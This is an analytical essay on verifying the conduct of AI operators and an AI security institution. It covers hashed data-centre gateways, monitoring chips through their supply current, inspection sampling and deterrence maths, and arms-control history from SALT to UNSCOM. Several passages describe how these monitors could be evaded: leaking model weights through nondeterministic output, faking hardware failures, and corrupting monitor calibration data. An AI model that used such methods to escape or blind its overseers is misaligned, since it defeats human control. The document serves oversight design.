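Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway for every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. The system would work like this:

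1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as arbitrary numbers in its header. It also evens out the timing of messages.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends the overseers only the hash.
3. The operator stores the contents.
4. The overseers later choose some hashes, and the operator must supply the matching contents to a secure computing facility. The facility reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output, without showing the contents to the overseers.

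An operator that changes or deletes a message after it has been hashed can't produce contents that match the hash. Overseers can therefore see gaps in the record, which they couldn't do with the operator's own log. They also don't have to check every message. If the operator has misreported one message in every 1,000, then 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported message.

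Cankaya and colleagues use passive fibre splitters to remove the usual need for both sides to trust the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter is an optical part that divides the light in a cable between two fibres and contains no processor. The overseers' processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The gateway also needs random numbers for overwriting messages. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

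The gateway would be most useful for enforcing an AI security institution's limit on copying itself elsewhere, which outsiders can't otherwise observe. It would also record every order to use force that left the data centre, so overseers could later check whether each had a human countersignature. But it would miss decisions made by a drone's own software. Spying on legislators would be harder to catch, because the secure facility would have to recognise their messages among everything else entering through the gateway, and the institution could spy from another site.

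The gateway would also leak. An AI model's output can vary slightly between identical runs, and an operator could hide data in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, which assumes that the whole centre only produces text and that the operator controls all of it.

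Making a model's output exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that helps with this. Even then, an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. That is far too little to send a copy of a model, but enough to send more than twenty map positions accurate to ten metres.

Nobody has built the gateway as hardware yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to try to defeat it. They also assume that data can leave only through the gateway. Somebody else would have to prevent the operator from sending data out by radio, over power lines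 or on a disk carried by a technician.

The gateway would record what left the building, but it wouldn't directly reveal secret work whose results stayed inside. Taps between the chips could show more of that work, but according to Baker and colleagues, tapping all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre.

### Reading a chip's work from its electric current

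An analogue sensor can measure what a chip is doing without relying on the chip's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of data, aiming to detect an operator that secretly trains a model while claiming only to run one.

Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and waiting. A statistical model learned the normal pattern from these recordings, and separate recordings were used to set a threshold. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current differed from the pattern by more than that threshold. It needed no examples of cheating, which is useful when overseers can't predict how an operator will cheat.

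On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The monitor's reliability depends on its recordings of declared work. In one experiment, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in the hardest case, where training ran alongside declared work with no limit on its share of the chip. It raised no extra alarms during normal work, so overseers would have had no sign that it had failed. An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail. When Kimpson used recordings of the idle chip to set the threshold but not to teach the model, the monitor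 missed all 188 bursts.

Overseers would therefore have to watch the chip while they made the recordings, and record over several days, because the current varied from day to day even for the same work. They should also run some training themselves to check that the monitor detects it. Some of this training should be hard to detect, because even the monitor with the corrupted threshold detected obvious training more than 99% of the time.

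Kimpson tested one chip and a small model, but companies train leading models on many thousands of chips. The hidden training also didn't adapt to the monitor. Kimpson didn't try a disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Against a different detection method, that disguise cut detection to 48–88%, though a second test raised it to at least 98%.

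Total power use reveals much less than the pattern of the current. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could not rule out. In their worst case, declared work takes up 42% of a chip's capacity. Hidden work that uses less precise numbers can run twice as fast, so the remaining 58% could hold 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform running declared work at full capacity (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

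The meter can't rule out hidden work because the energy a calculation uses depends partly on the numbers in it. On the Nvidia A100 chip that the researchers measured, the same kind of declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An operator could run its declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work, and the total would still look normal. The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that no real operator may be able to reach, but the researchers found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41.

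Overseers could reduce the limit on hidden computing to 5.9% of capacity under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, which include rerunning the declared work to measure how much energy it needs. If this figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide computing equivalent to 5,900 chips.

One power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip, which Baker and colleagues say could require millions of devices. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that such a meter could detect training hidden among declared work. Baker and colleagues say that overseers would also need better predictions of how much power each kind of work should use, and tamper-resistant server enclosures.

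Probes that measure electric current could help enforce a ban on an institution training its own successor. They would probably not help against spying, because summarising a legislator's messages would draw much the same current as summarising patrol reports.

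## How much checking is enough, and what follows a finding?

Even an instrument that both sides trust monitors only the place where it is installed, and overseers can't monitor every place. They have to decide how many places to check, how often, and how sure they need to be. These choices depend partly on what they will do when they find something, since a violator that expects no consequences has little reason to fear discovery.

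### Checking a random sample

Suppose an institution has 100 sites and hides unauthorized drones at two of them. Inspectors pick 20 sites at random and always notice a violation at a site they visit. The chance that they skip the first hiding place is 80/100, and if they do, the chance that they also skip the second is 79/99. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance of missing both, so the inspectors find at least one hiding place 36% of the time. This 36% is the scheme's detection probability, the chance that it reveals a violation that has occurred. To raise it to about 90%, they would have to visit 68 sites.

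| Sites in violation (of 100) | Detection probability with 20 visits | With 68 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Random visits are good at finding widespread violations but often miss isolated ones. An institution that knew this would put all its hidden drones at one site, unless satellite images were likely to reveal the crowding.

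Inspectors can also visit a small random sample of sites several times, drawing a new sample from all the sites each time. Five independent rounds of 20 visits have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the two hiding places if the violation lasts through all five (1 − 0.638⁵). Those 100 visits would be enough to see every site once, but if inspectors worked through a list without repeats, the institution could move its drones to sites they had already visited. With a new sample each round, moving the drones between rounds doesn't lower the chance of finding them.

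The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no system for checking compliance. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) proposes inspection spacecraft that would fire a beam of photons at Starlink satellites and look for the neutrons that a hidden warhead would give off. Inspecting all 7,852 satellites within five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead, would take 69 spacecraft of one design. Seventeen spacecraft could inspect a random tenth of the satellites, but a country that hid five warheads would then face only a 37% risk of discovery.

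Several weak checks can be strong together if a violation has to get past all of them. Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing, pointed out that to hide a new weapon, the Soviet Union would have to develop, test, produce and deploy it without the United States noticing. Even if American sensors had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, they would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). This assumes that the four chances are independent, which seems optimistic, because a country that had found a good way to hide the tests might well hide the production too.

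### Finding it in time

Overseers need to detect a violation and respond before the institution does something they can't undo. Suppose they run one round of 20 visits at the end of each month, the institution needs three months to put its hidden drones to use, and the overseers need one month to stop it. Only the first two rounds leave enough time to respond, so the chance of detecting the violation in time is 59%, compared with 89% if all five rounds counted.

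Each limit needs its own deadline. A monthly count might be fine for drones, but in the worst case Cankaya and colleagues considered, a data centre could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Deadlines can also go out of date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. The country that is behind could cheat and catch up. Both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so the later it cheats, the faster it catches up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7 months after two. A system that needed ten months to detect cheating would be quick enough at first but too slow a year later.

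### When does the risk of detection deter?

According to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), researchers working on arms control began to study inspection as a game between two strategic players in the 1960s. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control* that the ideal inspection scheme leads the inspected party to obey.

In the simplest version, an institution gains *g* if it breaks a limit unseen and loses *L* if the overseers catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Breaking the limit doesn't pay if this is negative, which happens when

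*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Nine times as large | 10% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A tenth | 91% |
| A hundredth | 99% |
| No penalty | Not even 99.9% is enough |

Even excellent sensors can fail to deter violations if the penalty is too small. If the penalty is a hundredth of the gain, sensors that catch 98% of violations won't deter an institution that cares only about its expected gain. If the penalty is twice the gain, a single round of 20 visits would deter that institution from using two hiding places, because the visits have a 36% chance of detecting the violation and deterrence requires only about 33%.

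The formula also assumes that a violator loses its gain when the overseers catch it. But the violator might keep the gain, for example if it has already used its extra drones to seize a power station. The expected penalty, *pL*, then has to exceed *g* to deter a violation, so a penalty smaller than the gain never deters, even if the sensors catch every violation.

*L* and *g* are hard to estimate, and *p* can be misleading. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the chance that an inspection takes place from the chance that it catches a violator. The product of these two probabilities has to exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, an inspection that catches 40% of violators isn't enough even if it is certain to happen. Inspections can also reduce the gain, an effect that *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts alongside the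 detection probability. For example, drones are less useful to an institution if it has to scatter them among small sites and can never test them.

Timing matters if the institution can count the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose that overseers have one inspection for two months, and that the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. If they always inspect in the same month, the institution can safely break the limit in the other. Their best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability one-third, and otherwise in the second.

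The overseers do better still if they announce these odds and commit to them. The institution then obeys as long as any inspections remain, but has no reason to obey after the last one. Overseers should therefore avoid a fixed annual number of visits that the institution can count down. They could instead draw lots every day, so that a visit the next day is always possible.

None of this deters a violator that breaks the limit by mistake, as the NSA seems to have done, or that values its goal more than anything the overseers could take away. The overseers then have to catch the violation in time to stop it, which takes a much higher detection probability than deterrence does. In Gan's model, a country gains 0.7 units if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter it (0.7 ÷ 2.2). But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68%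 of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but with most plausible figures, stopping a violator would take more monitoring than deterring one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose overseers check 100,000 drone flights, and one in every 1,000 breaks a rule. Their sensor raises an alarm for 90% of the violations and 1% of the flights that follow the rules. That makes 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. The share is this low, even though the sensor is fairly accurate, because a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all flights follow the rules.

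A second sensor can help a great deal if it works differently from the first. The table assumes that both have the same error rates.

| When the overseers count an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor goes off | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both go off, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both go off, but half of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause | 81 | About 500 | 14% |
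| Either goes off, with independent errors | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Two cameras on the same mast would probably share many of their errors, because fog or a flock of birds could confuse both. A camera and a radio receiver would share fewer. Requiring both sensors to agree raises the number of violations the overseers miss from 10 to 19. But the second check only has to cover the 1,089 flights that set off the first sensor, so it can be slower and more expensive, such as a human inspector.

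False alarms weaken deterrence if overseers punish the institution for them, because obeying the rules no longer protects it from punishment. If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, and overseers wrongly punish a compliant institution 20% of the time, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 50% to 60%. The general threshold is (*g* + *fL*) / (*g* + *L*), where *g* is the gain, *L* is the penalty and *f* is the chance of wrongful punishment. Making sensors more sensitive to catch more violations could therefore weaken deterrence if it also raises more false alarms.

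### How good does verification have to be?

During the debate over SALT II, Milburn and Watman defined adequate verification as the level that "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They argued that the United States had to notice a significant build-up while there was still time to react, but didn't need to catch every technical breach, because the purpose was to keep the treaty's benefits, not to win legal points.

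Critics wanted a stricter test. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* criticized the "relaxed" standards of the SALT era. Humphrey (1980), a US senator who opposed SALT II, noted in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* that the treaty allowed new missiles to be at most 5% larger in volume, while American estimates of existing missiles' volume were reportedly uncertain by about 10%. If that was right, the United States could not reliably tell a missile that kept the limit from one that slightly broke it.

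The US and Soviet governments also disagreed about how much verification mattered. According to SIPRI, the US arms control agency called it "the critical element" of arms control, while the Soviet government, in an official statement, opposed carrying it "to absurd lengths".

Overseers have a reasonable case for trying to catch every breach, because small violations can add up and a violator may use one to test how the other side reacts. But catching nearly everything requires very sensitive sensors, which produce more false alarms, or access to nearly everything, which the institution has more reason to resist.

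The SALT II test seems better for limits on quantity. An institution with 510 drones is hardly more dangerous than one with 500, so its overseers could accept a scheme that often missed ten extra ones. It would be a bad test for the ban on copying, because even one unauthorized copy might be a significant breach. Founders could avoid much of the argument by setting a target for each limit that states the size of breach to detect, the deadline and the detection probability. For drones, the target might be a 90% chance of detecting 50 extra ones within a month.

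### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article on what should happen after detection. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the answers that Iklé considered.

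Iklé didn't expect much from world opinion, because "memory is so short". Sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured country might not want to jeopardise its other policies. The country could also take military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé thought these would deter poorly if they went no further, because a cheater would see them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game, this means *L* is zero, so a cheater can expect to gain at any detection probability below 100%.

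More severe measures would deter better, but Iklé warned that they required a "double sacrifice". The injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A violator could ignore the threat if it doubted that the injured country was willing to do so.

The SALT record partly supports Iklé's pessimism. According to Humphrey, three questions about Soviet compliance took seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve after detection, and the United States accepted the Soviet position on all the significant ones. Humphrey also wrote that the United States threatened in 1972 to abandon SALT I if the Soviet Union did any of three things, then didn't even protest when the Soviet Union did all three. This is a hostile account, and some of the disputed conduct was arguably legal. But responses were still slow under a later president who took a harder line.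 The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years.

When many countries have to agree on a response to a violation, those it doesn't threaten have little reason to contribute. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries little in Iraq's. Reluctant countries can also dispute the evidence, sometimes with good reason. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, and some trusted American evidence less in later cases.

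Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly leaves Iklé's question open. Scher and Thiergart put enforcement outside the scope of their report. Koopmanschap and Barten cover the technical side of enforcement, such as cutting power to a data centre, but not the institutions that would settle disputes and impose penalties.

The obvious penalty for an AI security institution is suspension, but if it is the only body that enforces a weapons ban, suspending it also suspends the ban. In Gan's model, a threat is credible only if carrying it out leaves the injured side better off than doing nothing. Overseers who depended on the institution might not meet that condition, and the institution would probably know it. They could make their threats more credible by keeping a second body ready to take over, or by using smaller penalties that they would be willing to impose, such as closing one depot.

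### Responding to ambiguous findings

Many findings will be neither proof of a violation nor clearly innocent. SIPRI describes assessing evidence as much more subjective than collecting it, and as inseparable from the politics of the time. If overseers can only ignore a finding or declare a violation, they will often ignore it.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The right-hand column shows how overseers might apply them if a sensor reading led them to suspect that a depot held too many drones.

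| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | The institution has 24 hours to explain the count |
| Investigate the suspicious area | Inspectors count every drone at the depot and visit nearby sites more often |
| Use more intrusive checks | Inspectors see records that are normally secret, such as patrol logs |
| Order a precautionary pause | The depot's drones stay on the ground until the inquiry ends |
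| Impose a partial penalty | The institution's limit falls from 500 drones to 450 for six months |

The early steps make sense even when most alarms are false. If 8% of alarms are real, a response is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than about 11 times the harm it would do in an innocent one. A request for clarification easily meets that test, but grounding every drone in the country might not. As Milburn and Watman noted, the answer is also evidence, because an open reply gives some reassurance and an evasive one adds to the suspicion.

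Partial penalties are the most contentious step, since overseers may impose them on an institution that has done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues include them to deter violators from building up a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. If each incident has an innocent explanation and the overseers always accept it, the institution can far exceed its limits without penalty.

The overseers should agree on triggers in advance. For example, a sensor gap of more than six hours might lead to an inspection the next day, and two independent sensors showing more than 500 drones might lead to a pause. Without agreed triggers, the overseers will have to debate each response while the institution lobbies them, and those who want to avoid a confrontation can always ask for more evidence. Triggers also make it harder to bury a finding. Humphrey alleged that American officials had withheld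 intelligence about possible Soviet violations, in one case for almost six months. An institution that knows the triggers can stay just below them, though, so the overseers should keep the right to investigate for other reasons.

A refusal to be inspected needs to trigger its own response. Overseers could treat the refusal as a breach and, as Baker and colleagues suggest, also presume that the party committed the violation they wanted to check for. This shifts the burden of proof to the party that controls the evidence.

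The penalty for refusing an inspection may have to be larger than the penalty for the violation itself. Suppose an inspection would find a hidden violation 90% of the time. If the institution lets the inspectors in, it can expect to lose 90% of its gain and pay 90% of the penalty. If it refuses, it keeps the whole gain, so the penalty for refusing has to exceed those two losses combined. If the gain equals the penalty for a proven violation, the penalty for refusing has to be more than 1.8 times as large. Overseers could use a smaller penalty if they could also take away the gain, for example by cutting off the depot's fuel and electricity until inspectors had been inside.

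A presumption this strong would be unfair to an institution with a good reason to refuse, such as Iran's stated fear of further attacks. The institution should have another way to clear itself, such as admitting inspectors from a country it trusts more or handing over sealed recordings that the overseers can open later. It should also have a short deadline, because the institution could move hidden drones out of the depot while the two sides discussed which inspectors were acceptable.

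## What does observation cost, and who checks the observers?

An institution that keeps all its limits may still have a good reason to turn inspectors away. Evidence that it has only 480 drones could also reveal to an enemy where the drones are, which roads they patrol and where nobody is watching. The inspectors might misuse what they learn, or pass it to somebody who would.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

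*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a country could remove that fear by letting the other side look everywhere.

In one model of arms control, a country that could arm bargains with a rival that wants to prevent it. Inspections have to reveal enough that the rival would probably catch the country arming, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack, or to build more weapons of its own, than to keep the agreement. If inspections exposed no military secrets, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. When inspections do expose secrets, any amount that would deter cheating may also reveal too much for the agreement to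 hold.

Suppose an institution with 100 depots could hide drones at two of them, and overseers need a 50% chance of detection to deter it. They would have to search 30 depots, which gives them a 51% chance. If an enemy who knew the layout of more than 20 depots could cripple the institution, no number of full searches would be both safe and sufficient, because 20 give only a 36% chance of detection and 30 reveal too many layouts. But inspectors who counted drones on the tarmac without going inside might learn only a tenth as much from each visit, so 30 visits would reveal no more than three full searches would.

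Inspections can expose weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused, partly because inspections would have revealed how little war material it had. France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany, and the head of the Admiralty worried about showing "the bareness of the cupboard".

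Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid inspection. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s came to think their armed forces opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. An institution's claim that an inspection would endanger it is therefore another self-report that someone outside the institution should test.

The comparison with treaties is imperfect because a treaty inspector works for a rival, while an institution's overseers are the people it is supposed to answer to. The main danger for the institution is that information will leak to third parties. But if the institution enforces a weapons ban on the states that send its inspectors, those states could use the inspections to learn how to evade the ban.

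### Checks that reveal little

How much a check exposes depends on how much access it needs and which secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building the bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. To check the ban on building bombs, they might have to search many military bases, because the work is done on a small scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

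Sometimes negotiators can redesign a check so that it reveals less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. Negotiators settled for monitoring at the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining checks good enough.

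The table applies the same reasoning to an AI security institution, starting with the checks that probably reveal least. The order is a rough judgement.

| Check | What overseers learn | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Count drones leaving the factory | How many the institution has built | The rate of production |
| Store hashes of messages leaving a data centre | Whether the institution later changes its records | Roughly how much it communicates |
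| Count drones outside a depot chosen at short notice | Whether the declaration for that depot is correct | The depot's strength that day |
| Search inside a depot | Whether it holds hidden drones | Its layout and defences |
| Read patrol logs | Where the institution says its drones went | Routes, habits and gaps |

The last check is a poor bargain, since it exposes a great deal and the institution writes the logs.

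An information barrier can reduce the exposure by releasing only a yes or a no. Baker and colleagues propose similar tests for AI models that would run on protected hardware and output only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests of this general kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

Short answers can still reveal a lot when combined. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a drone's position can pick out one square on a map of a million. The two sides should therefore limit the number and type of questions. But if the institution sees the exact questions in advance, it can prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret and having an approved program restrict what information they can extract.

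Better sensors won't necessarily ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make agreements harder to reach if they help spies more than they help monitors.

### How the United States used the UN inspections of Iraq

From 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It depended on governments for technology and staff, and in early 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used it to spy.

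The US government confirmed part of this in January. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the government said it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, but the same services guarded Saddam Hussein, so the messages also contained information about his security. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the part about weapons and kept the rest.

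Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said his team would "dump" anything it found about Saddam's personal safety. In a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, he said the UN had run the programme at first but that this changed in March 1998, under American pressure. Newspapers, relying on sources close to UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, also reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes that December. Annan's spokesman rejected their account of Annan's views in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999).

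In March, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) made a more serious allegation, that the United States had hidden a second operation from UNSCOM. The commission's monitoring system covered more than 300 sites, and from 1996 a chain of radio relays carried its cameras' pictures to Baghdad. Gellman's sources said the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside them to intercept the Iraqi army's communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting the inspections but thought the operation was unlikely to be discovered.

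This account rests on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM, doubted the account because Iraqi technicians were "dismantling these stations all the time" and should have found the antennas. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and State Department would not comment directly, and that Annan, Ekeus and Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, all denied knowing of such an operation. A week earlier, the US government had appeared to deny placing agents in UNSCOM without its consent. The government's shift from apparent denial to declining to comment directly makes the story more credible but doesn't prove it.

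Inspections had already stopped when the reports appeared, because Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and the inspectors had left in December. The reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that they may have "fatally undermined" its credibility. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, though he had faced criticism in the Security Council before the stories appeared. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC that December.

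The spying also made Iraq's refusals harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam, which American agents were trying to do. Nearly all the obstruction was at sites such as his palaces and his security service's offices. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its refusals as a sign that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime. That seems too strong, since Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington may have had other motives. Still, Iraq had a reason to refuse inspectors even when it was complying, as Iran did after the bombing of 2025.

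In March 1999, a UN panel recommended hiring more staff directly, finding an independent source of money and buying equipment independently (Amorim, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). It also said that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get none back. UNMOVIC's plan, published in April 2000, adopted much of this (United Nations, 2000). UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments, whereas most of UNMOVIC's staff would be UN employees who could not take instructions from any government.

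These rules made it harder for a government to place its own technicians in the inspectorate, but they couldn't stop an inspector from passing on secrets privately. The plan also let staff tell governments what information would be useful, and such requests can reveal what inspectors know. An AI institution would have reason to ask for similar rules and for the right to examine the overseers' equipment.

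### Can guardians guard one another?

UNMOVIC had commissioners to advise its chairman, and a separate UN unit would audit it. These arrangements raise the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards, because each new layer of oversight seems to need another above it.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that the layers of guards need not go on forever. One way to end them is to have the guards check each other in a circle. With three guards, for example, the first protects the treasure and checks the third, the second checks the first, and the third checks the second. Voters can close a larger circle by removing officials who tolerate corrupt police, even though the police also watch the voters.

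Hurwicz says the circle works if watching makes people behave truthfully, but that condition assumes most of what overseers would want to establish. He also describes an agency whose staff shared bribes with their supervisors, who passed part of their share to their own superiors. Everyone was being watched, but the watchers all had a reason to keep quiet. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

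The inspection cases suggest that four things help watching succeed: rivalry between observers, separate funding, public data and no profit from collusion. Hurwicz doesn't give a full list of these conditions.

The hidden antennas in Iraq show the limits of relying on rivals to check observers. According to Gellman's sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed unexplained transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be spying from the UN's headquarters. Britain intercepted the message and asked the NSA about it in 1997, but the agency gave no explanation. UNSCOM's own technicians had also detected strange signals. Gellman mentions no warning to the UN from either Iran or Britain. Rivalry gave them a reason to look, but not necessarily a reason to tell the UN what they found. Iraq did accuse the inspectors of spying, but it probably would have done so even if the accusation were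 false.

Separate funding means that no observer depends on the institution, or on another observer, for its income. The watched party can still provide the money if it can't choose who receives it or stop the payments. Iraqi oil sales paid for UNMOVIC, but through an account that the UN controlled. Gujarat's reformed audits similarly separated paying for an auditor from choosing one. But if a single legislature funded every observer of an AI institution, one vote could defund them all.

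Voters need public data because they can punish only what they learn about. Public data also lets outsiders repeat an observer's count, so an observer can't easily hide a violation. But full publication would expose the institution's secrets. Overseers could instead publish old drone counts, sensor failures and the number of inspections the institution refused. Voters would still be a weak check if the institution could watch or intimidate them.

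Suppose an institution would gain 40 units from a violation that five observers can see, and each observer would gain 10 from exposing it. To get all five to collude by staying silent, the institution would have to give them at least 50 in total, which is more than it would gain. With three observers it would have to give only 30, so the violation would be worthwhile. If one government controls all five observers and would gain only 10 from exposure, a single bargain with that government may be enough to keep them silent. Deterrence therefore depends on the number of independent interests among the observers, not the number of observers. The Soviet and Japanese whaling observers had little to gain from exposing each other, because both countries were falsifying their catches.

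Rewarding observers for exposing violations also gives them a reason to invent some. Overseers could withhold the reward until a second observer confirms the finding from its own data.

Hurwicz also relies on "intervenors", people whose standards rule out corruption and who have the power to act. He thinks they may be rare, but a system that needs only one is easier to achieve than a system that needs everyone to be honest. If each of five observers independently has a 30% chance of being an intervenor, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them is. Hurwicz's argument shows that the regress can end, but not that any particular circle of observers will work.

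Brundage and colleagues instead propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI companies, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This is reasonable where voters and courts can check the government, but it would be weak if the government were colluding with the institution.

### When observation becomes a source of power

Stronger checks could move the danger from the institution to its observers. Observers who could see every depot and search every log might know more about the institution than its founders did. If it carried out surveillance, they might also learn a great deal about the public. They could blackmail officials, sell the positions of sensors or help a faction take control of the institution.

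Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and one of several guardrails they suggest is a narrow scope. Their system covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes small businesses and home computers. They concede that smaller uses may also be dangerous, and this gap is serious for an AI security institution because an unauthorized copy of an AI might run on far fewer chips. The institution's founders could limit the scope by owner instead of size, so that observers could examine any computer the institution owns but no private citizen's. Ordinary police with a court order would then deal with a copy on somebody else's computer.

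Observers should also be limited in how they may use the data. The UN panel said that the monitoring system in Iraq should serve only the purposes the Security Council had set. To make such a rule checkable, the observers' computers could record every search and send the record to a rival observer. The computers could also delete material unrelated to the limits after a fixed period, unless someone had challenged a finding that depended on it.

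Another safeguard is to separate observation from enforcement. The IAEA investigates whether states have kept their promises, then refers apparent violations to governments, which decide on penalties. An inspector who could also impose penalties would have more opportunities for bribery and extortion.

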